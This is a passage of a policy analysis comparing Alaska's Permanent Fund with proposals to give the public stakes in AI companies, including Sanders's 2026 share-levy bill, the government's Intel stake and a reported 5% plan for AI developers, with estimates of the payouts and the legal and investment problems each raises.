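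Supporters also say a merged fund would be protected from inflation because its earnings would stay inside it. As in Norway, this depends on the real return, which the trustees assume will be 5%, well above Norway's 3%. If the fund earned a real return of 4% and paid out a full 5% of its current value each year, it would lose nearly a fifth of its purchasing power in 20 years. This is less likely while the fund is growing, because the draw is based on an average of past values and so stays below 5% of the current value.

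An opinion piece in Must Read Alaska's *The Great Debate* objects that "automatic" protection amounts to hoping that the fund grows, and that a merger would remove the legal barrier around the principal. The present structure does force the state to stop paying when the reserve is empty, while a merged fund could keep paying through a long decline. But the barrier is a poor guide to what the state can afford, because it depends on which assets the managers happen to have sold and could stop payments from a healthy fund. A rule that lowers the payout percentage when expected returns fall would be a better safeguard, and Rietveld recommends reviewing the rate periodically.

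Merging the accounts would also give the dividend no added protection. Keithley (2026) argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that a merger by itself protects the government's revenue, and that any amendment should guarantee the dividend too. A rival resolution in the state senate, SJR 23, would do this by sending half of each draw to residents without a yearly vote, according to BillTrack50. With a $4.0 billion draw, each person would receive about $3,300, and the legislature would have to replace about $1.4 billion that now pays for services.

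None of these plans got far in 2026. The merger resolutions would have moved the reserve into the principal on 30 June 2027, but PolicyRisk's *Alaska HJR 10* and *Alaska SJR 14* show both still in committee in late May. As of July, SJR 23 had not moved since January, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who was elected governor in November and takes office on 7 December, plans to seek an amendment that tightens the limit on withdrawals. He also expects to propose a "moderate" dividend, according to Inquisitr's *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Alaska Democrat elected governor since 1998, AP projects*.

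### Effects on work and poverty

To test whether the dividend makes people work less, Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They argue that some people work less when they receive the money, but residents also spend it locally, so shops and restaurants hire more workers. Employment did better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

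Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023). They used changes in the timing and size of the payments, and found that the payments increased demand for workers but somewhat reduced how much people wanted to work. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the finding, but both rely on a single unusual state. Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980 and went through an oil boom and bust soon after, and no mix of other states can reproduce that history exactly.

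The dividend's effect on poverty is clearer. *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (Berman and Reamey, 2016) compares household incomes with and without the dividend and estimates that it lifts 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, roughly 2–3% of the population. This assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which the employment studies make fairly plausible. Children receive the payment too, so a family of four got $4,000 in 2025. That adds 16% to an income of $25,000 but less than 2% to an income of $250,000. Cutting everyone's dividend to balance the budget therefore costs poor families a much larger share of their income than it costs rich families.

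These studies are weak evidence about payments large enough to replace a wage. A dividend of $1,000 a year is $83 a month, and even the 2022 payment came to $274 a month. Almost nobody could leave a job on that, so the lack of an effect on employment does not show what people would do with $2,000 a month. A national program also may not produce the extra hiring. Alaska's dividend brings money into the state from oil buyers and investments elsewhere, whereas a national AI fund might raise much of its cash by selling shares to Americans, who would then have less to spend or invest in other things.

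## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: a 50% transfer with votes

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would pay Americans a dividend similar to Alaska's and give the fund half the votes in every large AI company, a power that neither Alaska nor Norway wanted for its fund. Sanders expects the first payments to be about $1,000 a person. When an NPR interviewer asked how much that would help, he replied that public representation on company boards was "the more important point" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, 2026).

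### How the tax works

Each company would pay the tax by issuing enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of the total. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, giving the Treasury 100 of 200. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Neither the board nor the shareholders could stop this, because the bill overrides any company rule that limits new shares.

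The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes that already exists. In the earlier example, the founders own a tenth of a company but cast 53% of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. The Treasury would get as many ten-vote shares as the founders have and would hold exactly 50% of the votes, while the founders' portion would fall to 26%. The Treasury could then block any decision that needs a majority, but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

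Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but that describes only the first transfer of shares. Whenever the company later issues shares to investors, or to employees as pay, it must issue an equal number to the Treasury. If the Treasury owns 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company sells 20 new shares to an investor, it must also give the Treasury 20. The Treasury then owns 120 of 240 shares, which is still half. Without this second tax, it would own 100 of 220, or about 45%.

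Buybacks could push the government's stake above half. If the company with 200 shares buys back 20 from private owners, the Treasury has 100 of 180, or almost 56%, and controls the company outright. American Action Forum describes the stake as permanently fixed at 50%, but the bill has no provision for reducing it to that level after a buyback. Managers who wanted to avoid a government majority could not buy back shares from private owners alone.

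A company that underpays would owe 60% of its equity instead of 50%, which means issuing 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones. The penalty for failing to file a return is $1 million, a trivial sum for most companies the bill covers. Large customers would also have to tell the Treasury what they buy from AI businesses and from which ones.

### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business, counting related companies together. Gross receipts are roughly total sales, so a company can owe half its shares while making a loss. The bill defines AI business as any activity "related to" one of four things:

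- **AI data centers.** These are sites that develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each, even if no AI model runs there.
- **AI computing infrastructure.** This covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for such sites or for training and running AI models at scale.
- **AI services.** A company provides these if it develops, distributes or sells a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year as training methods improve.
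- **Advanced robotics.** This means commercial or industrial machines that use AI to work at least partly without human control.

The bill would therefore cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably large makers of memory chips, warehouse robots and server racks. A construction firm that earns $200 million from building data centers might also qualify, depending on how the Treasury interprets "related to". The definition isn't limited to American companies, but the bill has separate rules for AI companies that move abroad, which would hardly be necessary if it already taxed foreign ones.

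Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, so that the Treasury gets half of the AI business alone. The separated AI company could not do any non-AI business. It also could not lend to a non-AI company, own part of one, share directors with one or form a joint venture with one. Non-AI companies could not own any part of it either, so a retailer with a stake in an AI developer would presumably have to sell that stake.

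Ninety days is very short, since large companies often need a year or more to split off a division. At Google, someone would also have to decide whether a search engine that answers questions with an AI model belongs to the AI business. The bill contradicts itself about companies that miss the deadline. One paragraph imposes no tax until the separation is complete, while the next taxes the separated company when the deadline arrives, even if that company does not exist yet.

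### The commission and its directors

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, located within the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose each member from a list and appoint them with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would submit the lists for the chair and for members with backgrounds in labor, AI, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would submit the lists for the vice-chair and for experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and because the bill does not stagger them, most of the first members would probably leave at about the same time.

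Commissioners and their immediate families may not own any part of a covered AI company or sit on its board. Nobody who worked for such a company in the previous two years can become a commissioner, and former commissioners must wait five years before working for one. While in office, commissioners must put their other shares in a blind trust, and for the first two years they must stay out of decisions that uniquely affect a former employer.

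The commission must publish a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company has done there, but no commissioner may serve on such a board. The reporting requirement may be left over from an earlier draft. Representatives chosen by the commission would sit on the boards instead, and as written, the report would not have to cover them. The commission would still publish its shareholder votes every quarter.

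The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It does not rank them, and earning a good return on the fund's investments is not one of them. The commission must place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allow, and these representatives must pursue the same goals. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue if they don't. The bill protects the representatives from such suits for pursuing these goals, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It also protects decisions of the whole board that advance the goals, and it overrides the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests.

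Suppose an AI developer could earn $10 billion from a product that would replace many office workers. The representatives could vote against the product to protect those workers, and private shareholders could not sue them for the lost profit. The fund would bear half of the loss, which would reduce future payments to citizens. Norway has the opposite rule, under which its fund is only for saving.

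### The payout

The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each fiscal year, minus reasonable running costs. The average is based on the fund's value on the last day of each month in that year. The money is for direct payments and for a "decent and dignified standard of living", including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. Payments of $1,000 per person would use nearly all of the $350 billion, so the fund could not also pay for health care or housing until it had grown considerably.

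The estimate assumes that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion in total and that the tax does not reduce their value. Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, was about 7% of that total, so most of the money would have to come from larger companies. If the tax led investors to value the businesses a fifth lower, the fund would start at $5.6 trillion and could pay about $820 a person.

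None of these payments would be automatic. In American budget law, an authorization permits spending but does not release money, so Congress would have to vote on the amount each year, as Alaska's legislature does.

The averaging rule is also worse than Alaska's five-year one. Nobody could calculate a year's exact payout until the year was over, and twelve months is too short to smooth out a crash. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion halfway through a year, the average would be $5.25 trillion and the payout $262 billion. The next year's payout would drop to $175 billion, or about $515 a person. For companies without a public share price, the Treasury could use the latest private sale or an appraisal and update it only once a year, so a fall in value might take months to appear.

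Under another clause, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. This removes any obligation to sell but does not prohibit sales, although Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. It is therefore unclear where $350 billion a year in cash would come from.

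### What else the fund could own

The fund would consist of the shares it collects and any income or gains from them. The bill does not authorize the commission to buy shares in other industries or countries. It cites section 9602(b) of the tax code, under which the Treasury invests a trust fund's spare cash in US government debt. The commission's general power to manage the fund might allow it to sell AI shares, but the proceeds would probably go into government debt.

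### Who would bear the losses

Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". Sanders went further in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), saying, "We're not going to lose any money, even if there is a bust".

The government would pay nothing for its shares. Shareholders are not responsible for a company's debts, and the bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. If every AI company went bankrupt, the Treasury would owe nothing as a shareholder.

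The public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in value. A 50% fall in AI shares would cost the fund $3.5 trillion and halve the dividend that people had come to rely on. The government would also collect less tax on profits and capital gains when more people needed help. The bailout ban covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still rescue AI companies with other money, and it would have more reason to do so if the dividend depended on them.

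The transfer itself would also leave some people worse off, including many members of the public. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has more than $40,000 invested in eight technology companies. If the tax applied to those companies' entire business, the saver would lose about $20,000 at once in return for a dividend of about $1,000 a year. The actual loss would probably be smaller because the tax would spare non-AI business. Most Americans would still gain, since a small minority owns most shares. Foreign shareholders would lose without receiving any dividend. If all of Nvidia counted as AI business, the Norwegian oil fund's $65 billion stake would shrink to about $33 billion.

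### Whether Congress can take the shares

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), published shortly before the bill, law professor Ilya Somin argues that the plan plainly violates this rule because taking half of someone's property is still a taking. The Supreme Court has applied the rule even to a New York law that made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for cable equipment. Somin argues that calling the transfer a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

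The transfer could be defended as a tax, since Congress has broad power to tax and the Supreme Court does not treat ordinary taxes as takings. The bill applies a general rule to every company above a threshold, and it leaves each owner's shares in place. But the new shares would halve the value of the old ones, and a court may well give that effect more weight than the transfer's legal form. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without paying for it. The case concerned physical goods rather than shares, but it suggests that a demand for specific property is harder to defend than a demand for money.

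The voting power weakens the government's case further. A tax normally exists to raise revenue, and a company can usually pay it in cash. This bill accepts only shares, and Sanders has stressed that he wants the votes more than the money. Congress could make the levy look more like a tax by accepting cash or non-voting shares, but that would mean giving up the votes.

The taxing power poses a separate problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. The standard example of a direct tax is a tax on owning property. Two states with equal populations would have to pay the same total, which is unworkable for a tax on companies that cluster in a few places. To avoid this, the bill labels its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, in this case AI business. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1911 when it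 upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. However, that tax was 1% of income, and a levy on half of a company's shares looks much more like a tax on property.

The Congressional Research Service notes only that companies or shareholders may challenge the bill. If they won on a takings claim, the government might be able to keep the shares but would have to pay for them. The payment, at $7 trillion, would be about as much as the federal government spends in a year, and the public would gain little from the transfer.

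In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute raises the related objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's findings describe AI as a "public resource" for this reason, but Congress cannot turn private shares into public property by putting that description in a law. The description may help persuade voters that the companies owe the public something, but it probably does little to answer the takings claim.

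### The president's power to fire commissioners

The bill allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress create such independent commissions. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it.

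Defenders of the AI commission could argue that it would act as a shareholder, not a regulator. It would not write rules for companies, judge cases or sue, which are the powers the Court discussed. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But the justices said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out an order from Congress against private parties. Appointing directors who can override a company's financial interests for public safety seems to fit that description. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history, but a new AI fund would have no such history.

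The president could therefore probably fire any commissioner at will. The congressional lists and the need for Senate consent would still limit the choice of replacements, but the remaining members could keep voting because the bill sets no quorum. A president could remove every commissioner who disagreed and influence half the votes in every large AI company through those who stayed. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want politicians like Trump to have that much control over an industry.

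Congress could reduce the danger by requiring a minimum attendance or more than a simple majority, two options that the Congressional Research Service describes for commissions in general. If the bill required five votes for any decision, at least one member from outside the largest party would have to agree, since no party may have more than four members. If the president fired the three members outside that party, the remaining four could not act. However, the commission might often be unable to vote its shares at all, even to stop something dangerous.

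### The effect on investment

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. The Hoover Institution points out that AI's value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. It warns that if investors, founders and employees expect the government to take part of the gains, they may contribute less and some may move abroad.

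In theory, a tax on existing wealth does little damage if it comes without warning and is never repeated. The companies have already built their data centers, and the owners of half a business still want it to do well. This holds only if investors believe that the government won't do it again, which would be hard to believe after a 50% levy. The Sanders bill isn't even written as a one-time tax, because it also applies to later share issues.

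Suppose an AI developer is worth $200 billion after the first tax, and the Treasury and the private owners each own half. The developer then sells $20 billion of new shares at a fair price to build a data center worth exactly what it cost.

| Owner | Value before ($ billion) | Value after, if only buyers get new shares ($ billion) | Value after, under the bill ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 100 | 100 | 110 |
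| Earlier private owners | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| New investors | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole company | 200 | 220 | 220 |

The new investors know the Treasury will get free shares, so they pay less per share, and the earlier owners bear the whole cost. The earlier owners lose $10 billion when the company raises $20 billion. They would break even only if the data center were worth $40 billion, twice what it cost. The same rule makes it more expensive to pay engineers in shares.

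A company could avoid the second tax by borrowing or by using its own profits. This may suit Nvidia, but it would work poorly for a developer that loses money and depends on investors. The fund could remove the problem by paying for its half of each new issue, $10 billion in this example, but the bill does not let it buy shares. Congress could also let the Treasury's percentage fall when a company sells shares for cash, as it would for any other owner, but the public would then eventually hold less than half the votes.

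The threshold would affect smaller companies. A startup worth $10 billion with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but slightly more revenue would cost its owners $5 billion. Some companies would surely hold back sales or keep part of their business where the law didn't apply. Investors in much younger companies would also have to allow for losing half the value of any that became very successful. Nobody knows how many would stop investing, because no country has tried a tax like this on its leading industry.

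Sanders would accept some slowdown in AI. He said in his press release that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", and he told NPR that AI could cause tens of millions of job losses and perhaps a catastrophe. For someone who shares those fears, less investment may be a benefit. But the fund's payments depend on rapid growth in AI companies, so the bill cannot fully deliver both the slowdown and the large dividends Sanders hopes for later.

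### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

BillTrack50 lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so he would have to introduce it again.

The Democrats will then control both chambers. By 4 November they and allied independents had won 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with two races undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs. But a tax bill like this one goes to the Finance Committee, which he will not lead.

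Sanders also seems to have other priorities. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that he said he would introduce several AI bills next year. The one he has definitely promised to bring back would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). A wealth fund is not among the Democrats' main AI plans, which NDTV Profit lists as lower electricity bills near data centers, independent safety assessments and legal liability for harm.

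The bill's main strength is public support. In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. That support might fall in a real campaign, because a short survey question does not mention retirement accounts or lawsuits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* shares Sanders's concern about concentrated wealth and does not rule out taking stock, but argues that there are better ways to reach his goals.

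President Trump likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but Sanders doubts that he would support this bill. CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026) reports that Trump promised on election night to veto Democratic legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate. Even if the Democrats won both undecided races, they would need at least 11 Republican senators. They could try to add the tax to a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority, but Trump could veto that too. Senate rules would also probably exclude the commission and the forced separation from a budget bill. The full plan therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before the next president takes office in January 2029.

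## US government stakes by agreement: Intel and the proposed 5% of AI developers

The US government can also acquire shares by making a deal with a company, which is quicker than passing a law like the Sanders bill. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already won. President Trump has since said the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5% stake.

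### How Intel's grants became shares

Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to revive American chipmaking, the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for new factories. A separate program, Secure Enclave, pays Intel to make chips for the Defense Department. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes how the government received Intel shares in exchange for the money it had not yet paid.

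| Source of the money | Government pays ($ billion) | Intel issues (million shares) | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants, paid at closing | 5.695 | 274.6 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, paid as Intel does the work | 3.175 | 158.7 | $20.00 |
| Total | 8.870 | 433.3 | $20.47 |

Intel (2025) described this as a 9.9% stake. It seems to have divided the new shares by the roughly 4.37 billion that existed before the deal. The stake is about 9% if the total includes the new shares.

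A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow until the government pays. If Intel's eligibility for these payments ends early, the Commerce Department gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying, and Intel cancels the other half.

The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making foundry business falls below 51%, and they expire in August 2030. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, the warrants would let the government buy $13.5 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. Selling control of the factories, which Intel does not expect to do, would therefore be very expensive for the other shareholders.

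The stake gives the government little say in how Intel is run. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it came without a board seat. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board opposes. It may vote freely only on matters that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The deal therefore gives management a large block of supportive votes, whereas Sanders wants the public's votes to restrain management.

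The government gained shares in Intel but also gave up some of its earlier conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August, the day the deal closed, reports that the two sides removed most workforce requirements and the government's right to a percentage of each project's cash flow above a certain level. They also removed the construction and production milestones that Intel had to meet before each payment, which had given the public some assurance that the factories would be built. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* suggests that dropping the commitments to build American factories may go against the spirit of the CHIPS Act. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks.

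### Pressure on Intel and the risks it disclosed

Intel agreed to the deal, but the government had a lot of power over the company at the time. Kasanmascheff describes the sequence of events in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. On 7 August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. They met four days later, and Trump then praised Tan. The Commerce Department proposed exchanging grants for shares on 18 August, and Intel signed on 22 August.

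Intel shareholder Richard Paisner has sued over the deal. His complaint cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief that the board might face unpredictable consequences if it refused the deal. Paisner also says the board learned of the demand only two days before the signing. The suit blames the directors for approving the deal without knowing all its terms, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). These are one side's allegations, though the dates alone show that the board had little time. Intel also needed the money because its revenue was falling.

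Intel warned investors about several risks:

- **The deal might be illegal.** A court, Congress or a later administration could decide that the government had no authority to make it. The Commerce Department can also change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws.
- **Other shareholders lose money and influence.** The government paid less than the market price, and it must vote with the board. Its stake might also discourage other companies from merging with Intel or investing in it.
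- **Foreign business could suffer.** Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. A large government stake could bring it under other countries' rules on subsidized companies.
- **Other governments might copy the deal.** Those that had promised Intel grants could demand shares instead.

An AI developer with many foreign customers would face similar problems. A foreign ministry that already worries about putting confidential documents into an American AI model would probably worry more if the US government owned part of the developer.

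### What the Intel stake is worth

At Intel's record closing price of $140.94 on 22 June 2026, the 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion. By 6 November the price had fallen 60%, to $56.28, and the shares were worth about $24 billion, Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. That is still 2.75 times what the government agreed to pay.

Trump said in July that the country had made "60 or $70 billion" on the Intel deal, and in September he put the gain at about $60 billion. Both figures are too high, because the gain was about $52 billion even at the June peak. The government could not have sold at the peak, since the agreement barred it from selling any shares until 27 August 2026.

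The $24 billion also includes shares that the government does not yet own outright. By late September, Intel had released only about 27 million of the escrowed shares. The Commerce Department therefore owned roughly 301 million shares, worth about $17 billion at the November price. It should get most of the rest if the Secure Enclave payments continue.

Whether the deal was good for the public depends on what the government would otherwise have done with the money. If it would have given Intel the grants and received no shares, the whole stake is a gain, minus the value of the conditions the government gave up. If it would have bought shares in other companies, the fair comparison is with what those shares have earned since. Intel's existing shareholders paid for much of the gain. Intel had promised the escrowed shares at $20 each, so its obligation grew as the share price rose. In the second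 quarter of 2026, Intel recorded a $12.5 billion loss on them, more than its net loss of $11.0 billion for the quarter.

The government's percentage has been falling as Intel issues more shares. Nvidia bought 214.8 million new shares in December 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the government's full 433.3 million shares were about 8.4% of the company. Intel (2026) then raised $23 billion in a public share offering, which must have reduced the percentage again unless the government bought some of those shares. Like any sale of new shares at market price, the offering reduced the government's influence but not the value of its stake.

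The Commerce Department, not a sovereign wealth fund, holds the shares. It may now sell them, but only through offerings that banks spread among many investors. The filings contain no rule on when to sell or how to use the proceeds. In spring 2026, when the stake was worth $36 billion, The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* noted that nobody had set out a plan for selling it. By default, money that a federal agency receives goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend it.

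Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the stake produces no cash income. Phillips notes that the government can wait for the price to recover because it doesn't rely on these shares to pay any bills. A fund that owed citizens a yearly payment would find it harder to wait. If it had promised them 5% of the June value, or about $3 billion, it would have had to sell 54 million shares at the November price, an eighth of the stake.

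### From Altman's equity tax to a 5% stake

In a 2021 essay, well before the Intel deal, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American Equity Fund that would give the public shares in large companies. Two yearly taxes would finance the fund: a 2.5% tax on large companies, payable in shares, and a 2.5% tax on the value of private land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of cash and shares, which Altman estimated would reach about $13,500 within ten years. The estimate is so high because the taxes would cover most of the country's corporate wealth and land, and Altman assumed that both would roughly double in value over the decade.

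OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund is less definite. The company released the proposal in a paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund's returns would be "distributed directly to citizens", but Tech Policy Press criticizes its mechanisms as vague. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the whole paper and was choosing researchers to fund to work further on the paper's ideas.

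The talks with the government are harder to document. Lichtenberg (2026) credits the news site Notus, in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, with first reporting that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times confirmed the story. Altman also spoke with Sanders, whose plan overlapped with his. Axios reported that stakes of 1% to 5% were under discussion. None of these private conversations produced a published offer.

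Trump, however, has publicly expressed interest, telling reporters aboard Air Force One on 5 June that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that his administration was talking about it. He gave no percentage and named no legal mechanism. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July.

The 5% figure comes from a Financial Times report that month. As Quartz summarizes it, Altman and his colleagues wanted the main American AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, each to put 5% of their shares into a government fund like Alaska's. It was unclear whether any of the others would agree. The plan may be real, but OpenAI and the White House did not respond to questions from several news organizations, and nobody has published the terms.

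OpenAI has an obvious reason to want its rivals to take part, because if it gave away 5% alone, its owners would bear a cost that Google's and Meta's shareholders would not. But almost all of OpenAI's value comes from AI, while a 5% stake in Google or Meta would also include a huge advertising business, and one in SpaceX would include rockets and satellites. The Sanders bill deals with this difference by requiring companies to separate their AI business first. The reported 5% plan does not specify whether it covers the whole company or only the AI part.

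### What 5% would pay

A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion from earlier in 2026. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, it would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 for each of some 340 million Americans. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a new funding round, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The table also uses Anthropic's valuation from June 2026. The last row gives the result per $1 trillion of value for larger companies such as Google and Meta, because their market values change daily.

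| Company | Value ($ billion) | 5% stake ($ billion) | Yearly payout at 5% ($ billion) | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier in 2026 | 852 | 42.6 | 2.1 | $6.26 |
| OpenAI, valuation sought in autumn | 1,400 | 70.0 | 3.5 | $10.29 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 965 | 48.3 | 2.4 | $7.10 |
| Each $1 trillion of another company | 1,000 | 50.0 | 2.5 | $7.35 |

Stakes in OpenAI at the higher valuation and in Anthropic would together pay about $17 a person. Adding companies worth another $6 trillion would raise this to about $61. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, as Sanders hopes to do, a fund would need 5% stakes in companies worth a total of $136 trillion. That is almost ten times the total his office assumes for a much wider group of AI businesses.

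The stakes could become much more valuable. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold from $852 billion and the fund kept its full 5%, the payment would be about $63 a year. But OpenAI would probably sell many new shares before then, and if that reduced the fund's stake to 4%, the payment would be about $50.

A 5% fund is thus a poor answer to mass unemployment, at least for the next few years. It might still give people a reason to care about the companies' success, which seems to be part of its appeal to Trump. He told reporters that people would like AI better if they benefited from it, but $6 a year seems unlikely to change anyone's opinion.

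The companies also lack spare cash for dividends. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that project total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so a fund would have to sell shares to pay even a small dividend. Lichtenberg calls a government stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That would be a fair description if the government bought new shares, as it did at Intel, because the company would receive public money, but not if the shares were donated, because OpenAI would get no cash and its existing owners would give up part of the company.

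### A sovereign fund or deposits for children

Officials have reportedly considered two ways to pass AI shares on to the public. One is a federal sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered a plan for one in February 2025. The other is Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in a 2025 tax law. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families, employers, charities and governments can add more. Children generally cannot withdraw the money until the year they turn 18.

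If the government received the $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI, a fund could keep the shares and pay all 340 million Americans about $6 a year. Alternatively, the government could sell the shares and divide the money among roughly 73 million children, giving each about $580 once. At a 5% real return, a newborn's $580 would grow to about $1,400 in today's money after 18 years. Under the second plan, adults would receive nothing, and neither would children born later unless the companies gave more shares.

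The law allows the children's accounts to hold only low-cost funds that follow a broad index of mostly American companies, such as the S&P 500. It excludes indexes for a single industry. The government could not put OpenAI shares into a child's account, so it would have to sell them first or persuade Congress to change the rules. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds in an index fund would spread the children's money across hundreds of companies, though the S&P 500 depends heavily on AI. It would also end the public's stake in OpenAI and any votes that came with it.

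A sovereign fund could keep the shares' voting rights and include future generations, but someone would have to decide how to vote. Nobody has published rules for the fund's board, its payouts or the sale of its shares. In the Los Angeles Times commentary, Steven Feldstein and Jodi Vittori of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warn that a federal fund under Trump could become "a source of graft". Children's accounts would be harder to misuse this way because each child would own a separate balance. It is unclear which children would qualify, who would sell the shares and whether they would all be sold at once. Selling $42.6 billion of OpenAI stock quickly could push down the price, and there is no public market for it while the company remains private.

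### Why Congress would probably have to act

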